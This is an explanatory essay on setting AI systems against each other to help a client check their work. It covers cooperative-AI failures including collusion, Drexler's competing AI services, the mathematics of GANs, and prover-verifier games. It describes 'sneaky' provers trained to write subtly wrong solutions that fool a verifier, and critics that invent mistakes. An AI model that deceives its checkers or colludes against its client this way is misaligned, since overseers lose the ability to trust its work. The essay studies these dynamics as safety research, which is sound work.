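# Setting AI Systems Against Each Other as a Safety Measure

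## What it means to set AI systems against each other for a client

In AI safety, an adversarial arrangement is one in which an AI system gains when another's fault is exposed or when its own offer beats the other's. Examples include a neural network that learns to detect another network's forgeries, a critic rewarded for finding mistakes, two debaters arguing before a judge, and companies competing to advise the same customer. In each case, someone needs work done that they cannot fully check.

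Suppose a town wants a footbridge and asks an AI system to design it. Nobody at the town hall can follow the structural calculations, and if they asked the same system whether the bridge is safe, they would probably get a fluent yes. So the town gives the design to a second system and rewards it with one point for each real fault it finds, taking one point off the first system's score each time. The second system reports that the calculations leave out the weight of wet snow. An official who couldn't audit the whole design can check this claim in ten minutes by looking for the snow load in the list of loads.

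The town here is the client, meaning the person or organisation that the AI systems' work should serve. The system that drew the bridge is the proposer, and the one that attacks the drawings is the critic. The judge, who decides between them, can be the client itself, a person acting for the client, or a weaker AI model. If the town had used only the first system, this would have been what researchers call consultancy, in which a single system argues for its answer unopposed. Consultancy is the usual baseline in experiments. Rival systems are worth having if they leave the client better off than one unopposed adviser would, even if they sometimes make mistakes.

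The town's scoring rule makes the contest a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. Not every adversarial arrangement is zero-sum. Two firms bidding for the bridge are rivals, but both lose if the town gives up on the project. To predict how rivals will behave under a given rule, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

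### Why conflict normally counts as a failure

Most research on groups of AI systems treats rivalry between them as a problem, with good reason. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) traced humanity's success to its ability to cooperate, and argued that machines acting among people will need the same ability. In one of their examples, a car has to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver will make room only if the car can commit to moving on rather than staying in the gap. Otherwise, both lose time and no one else benefits.

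Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sorted the possible failures by whether people want the systems to cooperate and how far the systems' objectives agree. In miscoordination, systems have the same objective but still get in each other's way. To demonstrate this, the researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in 2.

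They use "conflict" to mean any outcome among systems with partly different objectives that could have been better for one of them without being worse for the others. They cite an experiment in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best models of 2024 kept the shared resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

Collusion differs from the others because the systems cooperate and someone else is harmed. It arises where people want competition, and Hammond and colleagues give markets and adversarial training (training a system against attacks that an opponent generates) as examples. The footbridge is another example, because a critic that cooperated with the proposer would be of no use to the town.

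The scheme has no cooperation failures between systems with completely opposed objectives, since neither side can gain except at the other's expense. Hammond and colleagues note that such situations seem rare in the real world, so a client who wants a zero-sum contest will usually have to construct one, as the town did with its points. This can be worth the effort. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player that keeps to its equilibrium strategy secures at least a certain payoff whatever its opponent does, so it is possible to train a strong player without knowing which opponent it will face.

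Advocates of cooperation acknowledge exceptions. Dafoe and colleagues concede that cooperation does harm when it undermines competition that serves society, and they describe competition as a good teacher because it gives a learner a smooth and motivating series of challenges. In the first footnote of *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) write that cooperation between pricing algorithms is a problem because firms should compete on price, and that some approaches to AI safety rely on competition between AI systems, such as the debates that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. The rest of the paper is about how to achieve cooperation, but they add in the footnote that someone trying to prevent it can ask many of the same questions.

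### The payoff rule decides

A small game in the same paper shows how badly rivalry can go, even between systems whose objectives look nearly perfect. Two AI systems each supply one part of a service and choose that part's quality, a whole number from 0 to 7. The service's overall quality is the lower of the two numbers. Each system's payoff is that overall quality, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower number or 2 if they tied. The people who use the service care about its quality but make no choices in the game.

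If both systems choose 7, each earns 7 + 2 = 9. If one drops to 6, the service gets worse, but that system collects the whole bonus and earns 10, while the other earns only 6. The other's best reply is 5, which earns it 9. In general, against a rival at quality *q*, a system earns *q* + 2 by matching it, (*q* − 1) + 4 = *q* + 3 by going one step lower, and only *q* by staying above it. So the best reply to any quality above 0 is one step lower. The descent stops when both choose 0 and earn 2 each, which is the game's only equilibrium.

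Undercutting requires only that half the bonus exceed the loss from one step down, so on a finer scale a bonus much smaller than 4 has the same effect. Conitzer and Oesterheld conclude that systems arbitrarily close to perfect alignment can still end at the worst outcome, and they expect standard learning algorithms to reach it. The economist Kaushik Basu published the game in 1994 as the Traveler's Dilemma.

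Language models do follow this incentive. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, play a four-level version of the game against every model in the group. Two players who undercut all the way get 2 points each, and two who hold at the top get 5 each. The average payoff was about 2.19. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, still cooperated about half the time and earned the least. The instructions told each model to maximise its own points, so the result shows that models can find the undercutting strategy and will use it when their score depends on it. It does not establish how they would play with a client's interests written into the prompt.

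Tewolde and colleagues describe the game as two sellers setting prices. As before, the sellers undercut each other down to the lowest price on the scale, though both would earn more by holding firm. Their customers benefit because they pay that price. The players would have the same incentive to go low if the number stood for quality, but then a client who depended on that quality would lose.

The incentive can also be reversed, so that the bonus rewards the better answer. Suppose two proposers each answer a client's question, the client uses the better answer, and the system that gave it gets the bonus of 4. Each proposer's payoff is the quality of the better answer plus any bonus it receives. Against a rival at 6, a proposer earns 8 by matching and 11 by choosing 7. Against a rival at 7, it earns 9 by matching and 7 by choosing anything lower. Choosing 7 earns the most whatever the rival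 does, so both proposers choose it and the client gets the best answer on the scale. Reversing the bonus would have been enough even in the joint service, where overall quality is still the lower of the two choices. If the 4 points go to the higher choice there, the only equilibrium is for both systems to choose 7.

So rivalry is neither good nor bad for the client in itself. The two systems are equally selfish in both versions, and the result depends on what they compete for. But the version that helps the client assumes that the bonus goes to the better answer, and a client who could always recognise the better answer would have much less need of rival systems.

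### Competing proposals, reviewers and red teams

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) made an early case for deliberately building rivalry into advanced AI. He disputed the idea that AI development must end in a single self-improving, all-purpose agent. He expected general capability to come from a large collection of services, each focused on some task, and thought that such a collection would offer safety measures that a lone agent cannot.

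The argument starts from ordinary engineering, where people who develop complex systems analyse a design by several methods, compare competing proposals and send them to independent reviewers. Where it seems appropriate, they also have a red team attack the design while a blue team defends it. These checks require contributors, evaluators and testers who are independent of one another, which a collection of separate AI services can supply. Drexler held that the checks would keep working even for superintelligent systems, presumably because the reviewers would improve along with the designers.

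Drexler argues that developers can naturally produce AI systems that differ, and that this diversity is essential to the checks. He is responding to some writers who had argued that very capable agents would converge. In their view, two agents with the same knowledge, objectives and way of making decisions would in effect be one, so a second opinion would add nothing. Drexler's argument is based on engineering practice and has no experiment behind it. He also acknowledges that the same services would make it easier for somebody to build the dangerous kind of agent, so the approach mitigates the problem of controlling such agents but doesn't solve it.

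Drexler's later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), divides any large undertaking into proposing, choosing, executing and overseeing. For the footbridge, several generative models would compete to produce designs and critiques of designs. People would then choose a design, with advice from AI systems that compete to point out problems and discuss the options. Specialised agents would compete to carry out pieces of the work reliably, on budget and on time. Other specialised systems would monitor budgets, milestones and compliance with regulations, and report to people, who could revise the plan.

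Under this division, AI systems compete to advise humans, who make the decision. No single system has to be trustworthy. Drexler assumes that any of them may be deceptive and seeks reliability in how they are combined, which depends heavily on the systems staying independent of each other.

### Neighbouring ideas that are something else

In majority voting, several systems also answer the same question, and the client takes the most common answer. But no system gains by showing that another is wrong, and if only one notices that a design omits the snow load, the others outvote it. In an adversarial arrangement, a lone dissenter can win by making a point that the client can check.

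In self-correction, a system rereads its own draft or passes it to another, cooperative system for comments. This may well catch mistakes, but it lacks opposed incentives. The reviewer's reward does not rise when it finds a mistake, and the author and reviewer are often the same model working towards the same goal.

AI laboratories compete with each other, but nobody designed their race to inform a client. A laboratory can win it by releasing a stronger model sooner, whether or not anyone has exposed the faults in that model or in a rival's. When the same companies offer services to a client who compares their offers and can go elsewhere, they are in an adversarial arrangement, even if nobody designed it.

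### The argument in six premises

The case for setting AI systems against each other rests on six premises. If all six hold, a client who cannot check a piece of work has better reason to rely on it after a rival has attacked it than after its author has vouched for it. When providers compete, "fault" includes anything that makes one offer worse for the client than another.

1. A rival gains by exposing a fault. The critic of the footbridge earns a point when it finds a real defect and nothing for politeness.

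2. A real fault is easier to expose than to hide or invent. It takes the critic a sentence to point to the missing snow load. The proposer would have to work harder to disguise the gap, and so would a critic that wanted to make up a convincing defect in a sound design.

3. The judge can settle the disputed point. The official need not understand the whole bridge, only the particular claim on which proposer and critic disagree.

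4. The rivals do not share the same errors. If both systems learned the strength of steel from the same faulty table, the critic will pass the very beam that fails.

5. The rivals do not collude. Proposer and critic do not act together against the town, for instance by each keeping quiet about the other's mistakes. Hammond and colleagues observe that adversarial safety schemes tend to depend on the systems' having different objectives, and Drexler lists conditions, such as diverse systems and restricted communication, that should make collusion hard to sustain.

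6. Winning tracks what the client values. The town wants a bridge that stands, so the points have to follow the soundness of the bridge. They must not follow the polish of the report, a real danger given Drexler's warning that competition can favour advice for its appeal.

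## Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks, one that produces imitations of real data and one that learns to detect them. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed it as a way to generate new images from a collection of existing ones. They compared the first network to counterfeiters and the second to the police. Competition improves both until the police cannot tell counterfeit notes from real ones. A short formula defines the payoffs and a theorem describes the equilibrium, so it is unusually clear what the competition achieves and where it fails.

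### The contest between generator and discriminator

The generator, G, takes a list of random numbers z and turns it into a sample G(z), such as an image. Other random numbers give other images. The discriminator, D, takes an image x, which may be real or generated, and returns a number D(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is real. Training alternates between the two:

1. Draw a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones. Adjust the discriminator slightly so that its scores rise on the real images and fall on the generated ones.
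2. Draw a new batch of generated images. Adjust the generator slightly so that the discriminator's scores on them rise.

The discriminator stays fixed in the second step, but its score is used to adjust the generator. The computer works out how a small change to each pixel would alter the score, and how a small change to each of the generator's parameters would alter the pixels. Combining these slopes gives the gradient, which determines the direction of the adjustment. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed several discriminator steps for each generator step, but in their experiments they used one, which requires the least computation.

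A single objective describes both steps:

min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is the average over real images in the first term and over random inputs in the second, and log is the natural logarithm. Both terms are negative or zero. The first reaches zero when every real image scores 1, and the second when every generated image scores 0. Training the discriminator pushes the sum up and training the generator pushes it down, so this is a zero-sum game.

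### Why the equilibrium is a perfect imitation

To see where the game leads, hold the generator fixed and find the best possible discriminator. Let p_data(x) be the probability of x among real images and p_g(x) its probability among generated ones. The image x then contributes

p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))

to the objective. The derivative with respect to D(x) is p_data(x)/D(x) − p_g(x)/(1 − D(x)), and setting it to zero gives

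D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)).

If the discriminator sees equal numbers of real and generated images, its best score for an image x is the fraction of copies of x that are real.

Now put D* back into the objective. Let m be the average of the two distributions, (p_data + p_g)/2. Then D* equals half of p_data/m, and 1 − D* equals half of p_g/m. Each half contributes −log 2, which makes −log 4 in total. What remains is the average of log(p_data/m) over real images plus the average of log(p_g/m) over generated ones. These averages are Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Half their sum is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, or JSD:

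JSD = ½ KL(p_data ‖ m) + ½ KL(p_g ‖ m)

Against the best discriminator, the generator minimises −log 4 + 2 × JSD, where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the data's distribution and the generator's. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and reaches its maximum of log 2, about 0.693, when they do not overlap. The generator therefore does best by reproducing the data's distribution exactly. The discriminator then gives every image a score of ½, and the objective equals −log 4, or about −1.386.

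A collection with only two kinds of image makes this concrete. Half the real images show cats and half show dogs, but the generator produces cats 90% of the time. The best discriminator gives a cat 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) = 0.357 and a dog 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.833. The value of the objective is

0.5 log 0.357 + 0.5 log 0.833 + 0.9 log 0.643 + 0.1 log 0.167 ≈ −1.18.

This is about 0.20 above the optimum, so the divergence is about 0.10. Dogs score much higher than cats, so training pushes the generator to produce more dogs.

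The theorem assumes that the discriminator finds its best response at every stage and that training can change the generator's probabilities directly. Real training instead adjusts the parameters of two neural networks in small steps, and the convexity required by the proof does not hold for those parameters. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) states that no theory predicted whether such training should converge, and in practice it often did not.

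### When the discriminator is too good

A very confident discriminator gives the generator almost no training signal, even though, by the theorem, a stronger discriminator should provide a more accurate target. The generator's part of the objective is log(1 − D), whose slope with respect to the discriminator's raw score (the number the network computes before squeezing it into the range from 0 to 1) is −D. For a poor fake with D = 0.001, the signal is a thousandth of its maximum. This vanishing gradient problem is worst early in training, when the generator has the most room to improve.

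Goodfellow and colleagues had already found a simple remedy, which is to train the generator to maximise log D instead. The slope is then 1 − D, or 0.999 for the same poor fake. Most GANs have used some version of this change. Because the two payoffs no longer sum to zero, GANs are usually not zero-sum, even though they are the textbook example of a zero-sum contest between networks.

Only a very thin slice of all possible arrangements of pixels looks like photographs, and a generator's outputs also fill only a thin slice. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) proved that two such slices generally barely overlap. A perfect discriminator then exists, and its score is flat around almost every image. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at log 2 however close the fakes come to the real images, so getting closer does not improve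 the generator's score. In one experiment, they froze a generator after 25 passes through the data, when its images were already remarkably good, and trained a new discriminator against it. The discriminator could reach 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 updates.

The Wasserstein distance avoids the plateau. It treats each distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* gives an example in which all the real data lie at 0 and all the generated data at 10, so the Wasserstein distance is 10. If the generator moves its output to 1, the distance falls to 1, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at log 2.

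*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) turned this into a training method. Its discriminator can output any number, but the slope of its output is limited. It is trained to maximize the gap between its average score on real data and its average score on fakes. The limit keeps the discriminator's output from flattening out, so developers can train it as far as they like, and the method updates it five times for each update of the generator. To enforce the limit, the method clips every parameter to between −0.01 and 0.01, an approach Arjovsky and colleagues called "clearly terrible".

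### Collapse and cycling

The cats and dogs example also shows that a generator can fail even when it responds optimally to the discriminator. The discriminator above scores dogs at 0.833 and cats at 0.357, so the generator does best by producing only dogs. The best discriminator against that generator scores dogs at 0.333 and cats at 1. The divergence has risen from 0.10 to 0.22, and the generator now does best by producing only cats. It can keep alternating like this without ever producing a mix of both.

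Mode collapse occurs when a generator produces only a few of the kinds of example in its training data. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* reports that complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common, as when many outputs show the same dog from different angles. It traces the problem to the order of moves. In the theorem, the generator chooses while anticipating the discriminator's best reply. If the generator instead replies to a discriminator that has already moved, its best choice is to produce only the image that the discriminator currently scores highest. Training both in small simultaneous steps does not clearly favour either order, and often ends up closer to the second, which leads to collapse.

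Both of the early remedies in the tutorial penalize repetition. Minibatch features let the discriminator compare each image with others in the same batch, so it can detect fakes that are too similar to one another. Unrolling simulates the discriminator's next few updates and lets the generator learn from the result, so the generator no longer benefits from filling the batch with dogs. Simulating a full response would take tens of thousands of updates, but ten or fewer noticeably reduced the problem.

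The back-and-forth has a purer form in the game min over x, max over y of xy. One player lowers the product by changing x, and the other raises it by changing y. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both take simultaneous steps of size 0.1 along their own gradients, then

new x = x − 0.1y, new y = y + 0.1x.

From (1, 1) the players move to (0.9, 1.1) and then to (0.79, 1.19). The squared distance from the solution grows from 2 to 2.02 to 2.0402. The cross terms cancel at every step, so each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + 0.1² = 1.01, and it doubles in about 70 steps. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral without reversing it, and infinitely small ones trace a circle, so the players never get closer to the solution even though each is always moving to improve its own payoff.

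Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, compared ways to stop the players from spiralling away from equilibrium. If the players take turns, the distance stays bounded but does not shrink to zero. Extrapolation does better because each player responds to where its opponent is going. Each player first computes where both would land after an ordinary step, then moves from its original position using the gradient at that future point. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies the squared distance by 0.9901, so the players spiral inwards.

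Shugart and Altschuler (2025) gave a more surprising answer in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*. They kept the ordinary updates but took some of the steps backwards. First x steps forwards while y steps backwards, and then they swap. From (1, 1) with steps of 0.1, the players go to (0.9, 0.9) and then to (0.99, 0.99), so every pair of steps brings both 1% closer to zero. They proved convergence for a broad class of well-behaved games, but games between neural networks are outside that class.

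*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) shows that the circling in the product game also occurs in a tiny GAN. All the real data lie at the point 0, the generator places its output at a single point, and the discriminator is a straight line through the origin. When the output is too far right, the discriminator tilts the line to push it left. The tilt keeps growing as the output approaches 0 and is steepest when it arrives. The payoffs give the discriminator no incentive to level the line at that point, so the generator overshoots. The line then has to tilt the other way, and the process repeats.

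Mescheder and colleagues supplied that missing incentive by penalizing the discriminator for having a steep slope at real data. When the generator's output matches the data, the line goes flat and nothing pushes the generator away. They proved that training with this penalty converges if it starts near enough to the solution. They also showed that Wasserstein GANs do not always converge with a fixed number of discriminator updates, so a better measure of distance had not stopped the cycling.

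### From image generators to language models

By the early 2020s, GANs had a reputation for needing many unexplained tricks, and diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise over many steps, had become the usual choice for images. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that this reputation was out of date. Their model, R3GAN, drops the tricks and combines two ideas. The first is to have the discriminator score each fake relative to a real image, so the generator can no longer succeed by pushing all its fakes just past a single boundary. The second is to apply slope penalties to both real and generated images.

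In a test on images of 1,000 kinds, the generator produced all 1,000 when trained with both penalties and the paired comparison. With both penalties and the classic objective, it produced 693. With only the penalty on real images, training broke down under either objective. The theory guarantees convergence near the solution, but the networks are far from it early in training.

R3GAN's images of faces scored 2.75 on the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). StyleGAN2, a leading older GAN, scored 3.78. A well-known diffusion model scored 4.98 and needed 200 runs of its network per image, while R3GAN needs one. R3GAN's images were about as varied as those of diffusion models, or slightly less so. Huang and colleagues had not tested it on large text-to-image tasks or on the broad ImageNet collection above 64 by 64 pixels, so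 their results are good evidence that GAN training can be simple but weaker evidence that GANs could replace the largest image generators. Other researchers have since used R3GAN where data are scarce. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025), for example, applies it to images of embryos.

More often, developers now add a discriminator to a diffusion model they have already trained, usually to make it faster. The discriminator trains the model to produce in one or a few steps what used to take many. *One-Forcing* (2026) traces a series of such methods from single images to video. *SeedVR2* (2025), for example, presents a model that restores and enlarges a video in one step, trained with a discriminator that starts as a copy of the trained diffusion network. *Autoregressive Adversarial Post-Training for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation*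 (2025) describes a system that streams video, running the network once for each new frame in the video's compressed representation, and credits the discriminator with making it possible to train on long videos. A discriminator only judges whether footage looks real, so it needs no matching recording for each generated clip.

Another reason to use a discriminator is quality. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) compares two copies of the same trained model that were trained further on the same data for the same time, one with a discriminator and one without. The copy with the discriminator did better on most measures, for both of the models tested. *MoGAN* (2025) uses a discriminator to make movement in video more natural. It is hard to write a rule for what to reward in this case, but a discriminator can learn one from examples.

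For a long time, GANs could not be used to generate text, because a generator learns from small changes to its output and a word cannot be changed slightly. The tutorial suggested reinforcement learning as one way around this. Recent work takes this approach, using the discriminator's score for a whole answer as a reward and training the language model to write answers that score higher.

One application is distillation, in which a smaller student model learns from a stronger teacher. If the teacher is available only as a commercial service, the student's developers can see only the text it produces. The standard method, as *SODA* (2026) explains, is to train the student to reproduce the teacher's answers. The student then gets no feedback on its own answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a discriminator that learns to score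 the teacher's answers above the student's, and rewarded the student for narrowing the gap. A student with 14 billion parameters became comparable to its teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, on a set of chat prompts. Another language model, GPT-4o, graded the answers, so the result shows that a model rated them similarly, not that they were equally good.

The same problems have appeared when the method is applied to language. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the learned reward depends on which student answers the discriminator has seen, and makes it more stable by keeping old comparisons in the training data. The example of cats and dogs suggests why this helps. A discriminator that has seen only the latest, all-dog generator gives cats a perfect score. If it also trains on an equal number of images from the earlier generator, its optimal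 scores are 0.526 for cats and 0.476 for dogs, so the generator gains little by switching back to cats. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) identifies another problem in how the discriminator's scores are converted into rewards. *TAD* (2026) applies the approach to robots, using a reward learned from recordings of a teacher's movements.

Human work can replace the teacher's. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained a model on expert answers alone, with no program to check whether its own answers were correct. Their discriminator sees an expert's answer next to the model's and tries to pick out the expert's. Learning to resemble experts made the model more accurate on problems with definite answers. Compared with strong methods that also lack a checker, its accuracy was 13.7 percentage points higher on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle,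 and 8.2 points higher on a set of mathematics problems. In poetry, its win rate against expert poems rose by 19.1 points.

### A convincing fake is not a true statement

This rivalry is productive largely because the discriminator has access to real data. The generator never sees any and, as the tutorial points out, learns about the data only through the discriminator, which acts "more like a teacher" than an opponent. Whoever runs the training knows which images are real, so nobody has to judge between the two networks, and the discriminator is penalized for labeling a real image fake. The critic of the footbridge has no collection of correct designs for that particular river to check against.

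It also helps that the contest ends before the client is involved. The two networks exchange scores and gradients during training, and then the developer discards the discriminator and delivers the generator, or only its images. Neither network ever communicates with the client, so training cannot reward either one for flattering or misleading the client. If training cycles or collapses, the developer loses time and computing power but can go back to an earlier version.

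At equilibrium, the discriminator gives every image a score of ½ because it can no longer tell real images from generated ones. That is success for someone who wants realistic pictures, but a town that wants to know whether its bridge is safe needs a critic that can still find faults at the end.

A discriminator detects ways in which the generator's output looks different from the data. Suppose the town trained a generator on approved engineering reports. It would soon learn to include a line for the snow load, because real reports have one. But a wrong figure for this bridge would lower its reward only if the discriminator could recognise the error, and that may require doing the calculation. Even at a perfect equilibrium, the generator would make mistakes as often as the engineers did.

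Discriminators learn shortcuts when they can. *TraceForge* (2026) trains a generator to imitate the written reasoning of language models. A smaller model was first assumed to be adequate as the discriminator, but within a few hundred steps it had come to rely on shortcuts. It could still tell real reasoning from imitations it had not seen before, but it gave the generator nothing to learn from, so it was replaced with a discriminator at least as large as the generator. Long reasoning is also difficult to judge. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) has its discriminator score reasoning in slices, because verdicts on a whole chain of thousands of tokens were often unreliable.

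*Right in the Right Way* (2026) tests separately for correctness and plausibility. A program called a verifier first checks whether the model's output is correct. The discriminator's score for how closely the output resembles human work counts only if the output passes. The discriminator also trains only on correct outputs, so it has to learn what distinguishes a good human answer from one that is merely correct. This removes the reward for persuasive errors, but only for tasks where someone can write a verifier.

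## Training language models against an opponent

For most tasks, nobody can write a program that checks whether a model's reasoning is right, so developers have tried training a second language model to do the checking. Such a checker easily learns what good answers look like and then accepts any answer that looks similar. A prover-verifier game counters this by adding a deceptive author, which is rewarded for writing wrong answers that the checker accepts. A related design trains a model against an attacker that searches for inputs that make the model misbehave. In both cases, as with GANs, the opponent is used only during training.

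### Prover-verifier games

The idea comes from complexity theory, which studies what a weak but trusted verifier can learn from a powerful, untrusted prover. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a game between neural networks. The verifier is rewarded for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover is rewarded when the verifier says yes, whether or not yes is the right answer. So the two cooperate when the right answer is yes and compete when it is no. The game succeeds if the verifier is complete, meaning some prover can convince it of every true yes, and sound, meaning no prover can convince it of a false one.

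The order of moves matters as much as the payoffs. Suppose the prover has to commit to a strategy first, and that yes and no are equally likely. The prover's loss on each question is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the verifier gives to yes. If its messages carry no information, the verifier can only answer ½, and the prover loses log 2, or about 0.69. If its messages let the verifier become 90% sure either way, the average loss is

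½(−log 0.9) + ½(−log 0.1) ≈ 1.20.

The prover therefore does best by sending nothing useful. If the verifier commits first instead, the prover's best reply is to supply a real proof wherever one exists. Anil and colleagues proved that the equilibria of this version are exactly the complete and sound protocols. The verifier must also commit before it sees the problem. Otherwise it could adopt the rule "always say yes" when the answer is yes.

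They tried the game on two toy tasks. In one, the verifier had to tell the colour of a small plus sign in a 10-by-10 grid, but could look at only part of the grid. The prover learned to send the coordinates of a blue plus or, if there was none, of the patch that looked most like one. To stress-test the verifier, they then froze it and kept training the prover to fool it. The verifier still rejected almost every false claim, even when an optimiser tuned the messages directly. A verifier trained alongside a prover that always cooperated accepted all the false claims.

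Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, brought the game to language models. They worked at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family, on school mathematics problems whose answers they already knew. A single large model played two provers, depending on its instructions. The helpful prover earned most for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier found convincing. The verifier, in the main experiment about a thousandth of the prover's size measured by training compute, learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Each round had two steps:

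1. Train a fresh verifier on solutions from the original model and from the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct.
2. Hold that verifier fixed and train the prover against it, assigning the helpful or the sneaky role at random.

One sneaky solution from a late round shows how subtle an error the verifier had to catch. In the problem, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint, a gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50, and they split the bill. The solution adds up the rooms correctly but calculates 1,150/400 as 3.25, so it rounds up to four gallons and charges each flatmate $100. The correct figure is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each owes $75. Every other step is sound, whereas sneaky solutions from early rounds contained several obvious mistakes and non sequiturs.

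Kirchner and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether solutions that a small model could check would also be easier for people to check. In the main study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model only to get the right answer. It became accurate, but it solved each problem several times over and eventually wrote largely unintelligible text, and the contractors became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, they did about as well as on solutions from the original model, which solved substantially fewer problems.

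This is encouraging for the second premise, that a real fault is easier to expose than to hide. The sneaky prover also needed more and more training to find a convincing error. To check that the verifier had not just adapted to one opponent, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers separately, under three different rewards. After the first round, none beat a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. A verifier a tenth of that size stayed vulnerable to two of the three until the last of the five rounds.

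A pilot study also provides evidence against the premise, because contractors became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors over the rounds. The study had only ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues call it potentially flawed, so I would not put much weight on the size of the effect.

The direction is plausible, though, because training rewards the sneaky prover for this. Both provers are the same model under different instructions, so the developer cannot discard the sneaky one and keep the other.

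The game also depends on details that look minor. Training became unstable and the solutions degenerated when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it stopped becoming more robust, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Under a reward that put fulfilling the role ahead of being convincing, the two provers quickly developed different styles. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the styles instead of the errors, the same kind of shortcut that discriminators take.

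### The legibility tax

Making solutions checkable reduced accuracy. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the test problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They suspected that it arose partly because the model's working also had to serve as its proof, and suggested having one model find the answer and another write it up.

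Kim and Lee (2026) built a version of this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first train a solver only for correctness, then freeze it. A faithful translator rewrites the solver's solution and is rewarded for keeping the solver's answer while convincing the verifier. A sneaky translator receives the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, as before. They proved that, if the verifier commits first, the equilibria are exactly the cases in which the translator is faithful and the verifier accepts its write-up of every correct answer and rejects every argument for a wrong one.

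In the experiment, the solver and translators started from Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from 2023, and the verifier started from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The solver got 57.0% of school mathematics problems right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A prover trained in the ordinary game got only 22.3% of the problems right.

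That last figure probably exaggerates the tax. The ordinary prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its poor score. They ran no tests with people, and report only that the translated solutions generally became shorter and more structured. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that rewriting a solution can preserve its answer, but hardly any evidence that the rewriting helps a person check it. The solver was also wrong on 43% of the problems, and a faithful translator writes up those wrong answers too, so a client would depend on the verifier to reject them.

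Both versions need problems with known answers. The hope is that a model trained to be checkable on these problems will stay checkable on others, but neither experiment tested this.

### A helpful critic and a misleading one

The provers described so far try to persuade someone else. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead has the prover judge criticism of its own solution. In its critic-discernment game, the prover first solves a mathematics problem. If the solution is wrong, a helpful critic points to the mistake without correcting it. If the solution is right, a misleading critic invents a mistake. The prover has to decide whether to change its answer without knowing which critic it faces.

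| First answer | Answer after the critique | Prover's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 + η | Misleading critic: 0 |
| Right | Wrong | η | Misleading critic: 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | Helpful critic: 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | Helpful critic: 0 |

The bonus η makes a correct first answer worth more than one reached with help. A model that always gave in to the critic would abandon every correct answer, but it would miss every useful correction if it never gave in. After each round, each of the three roles trains further on the exchanges in which it did well.

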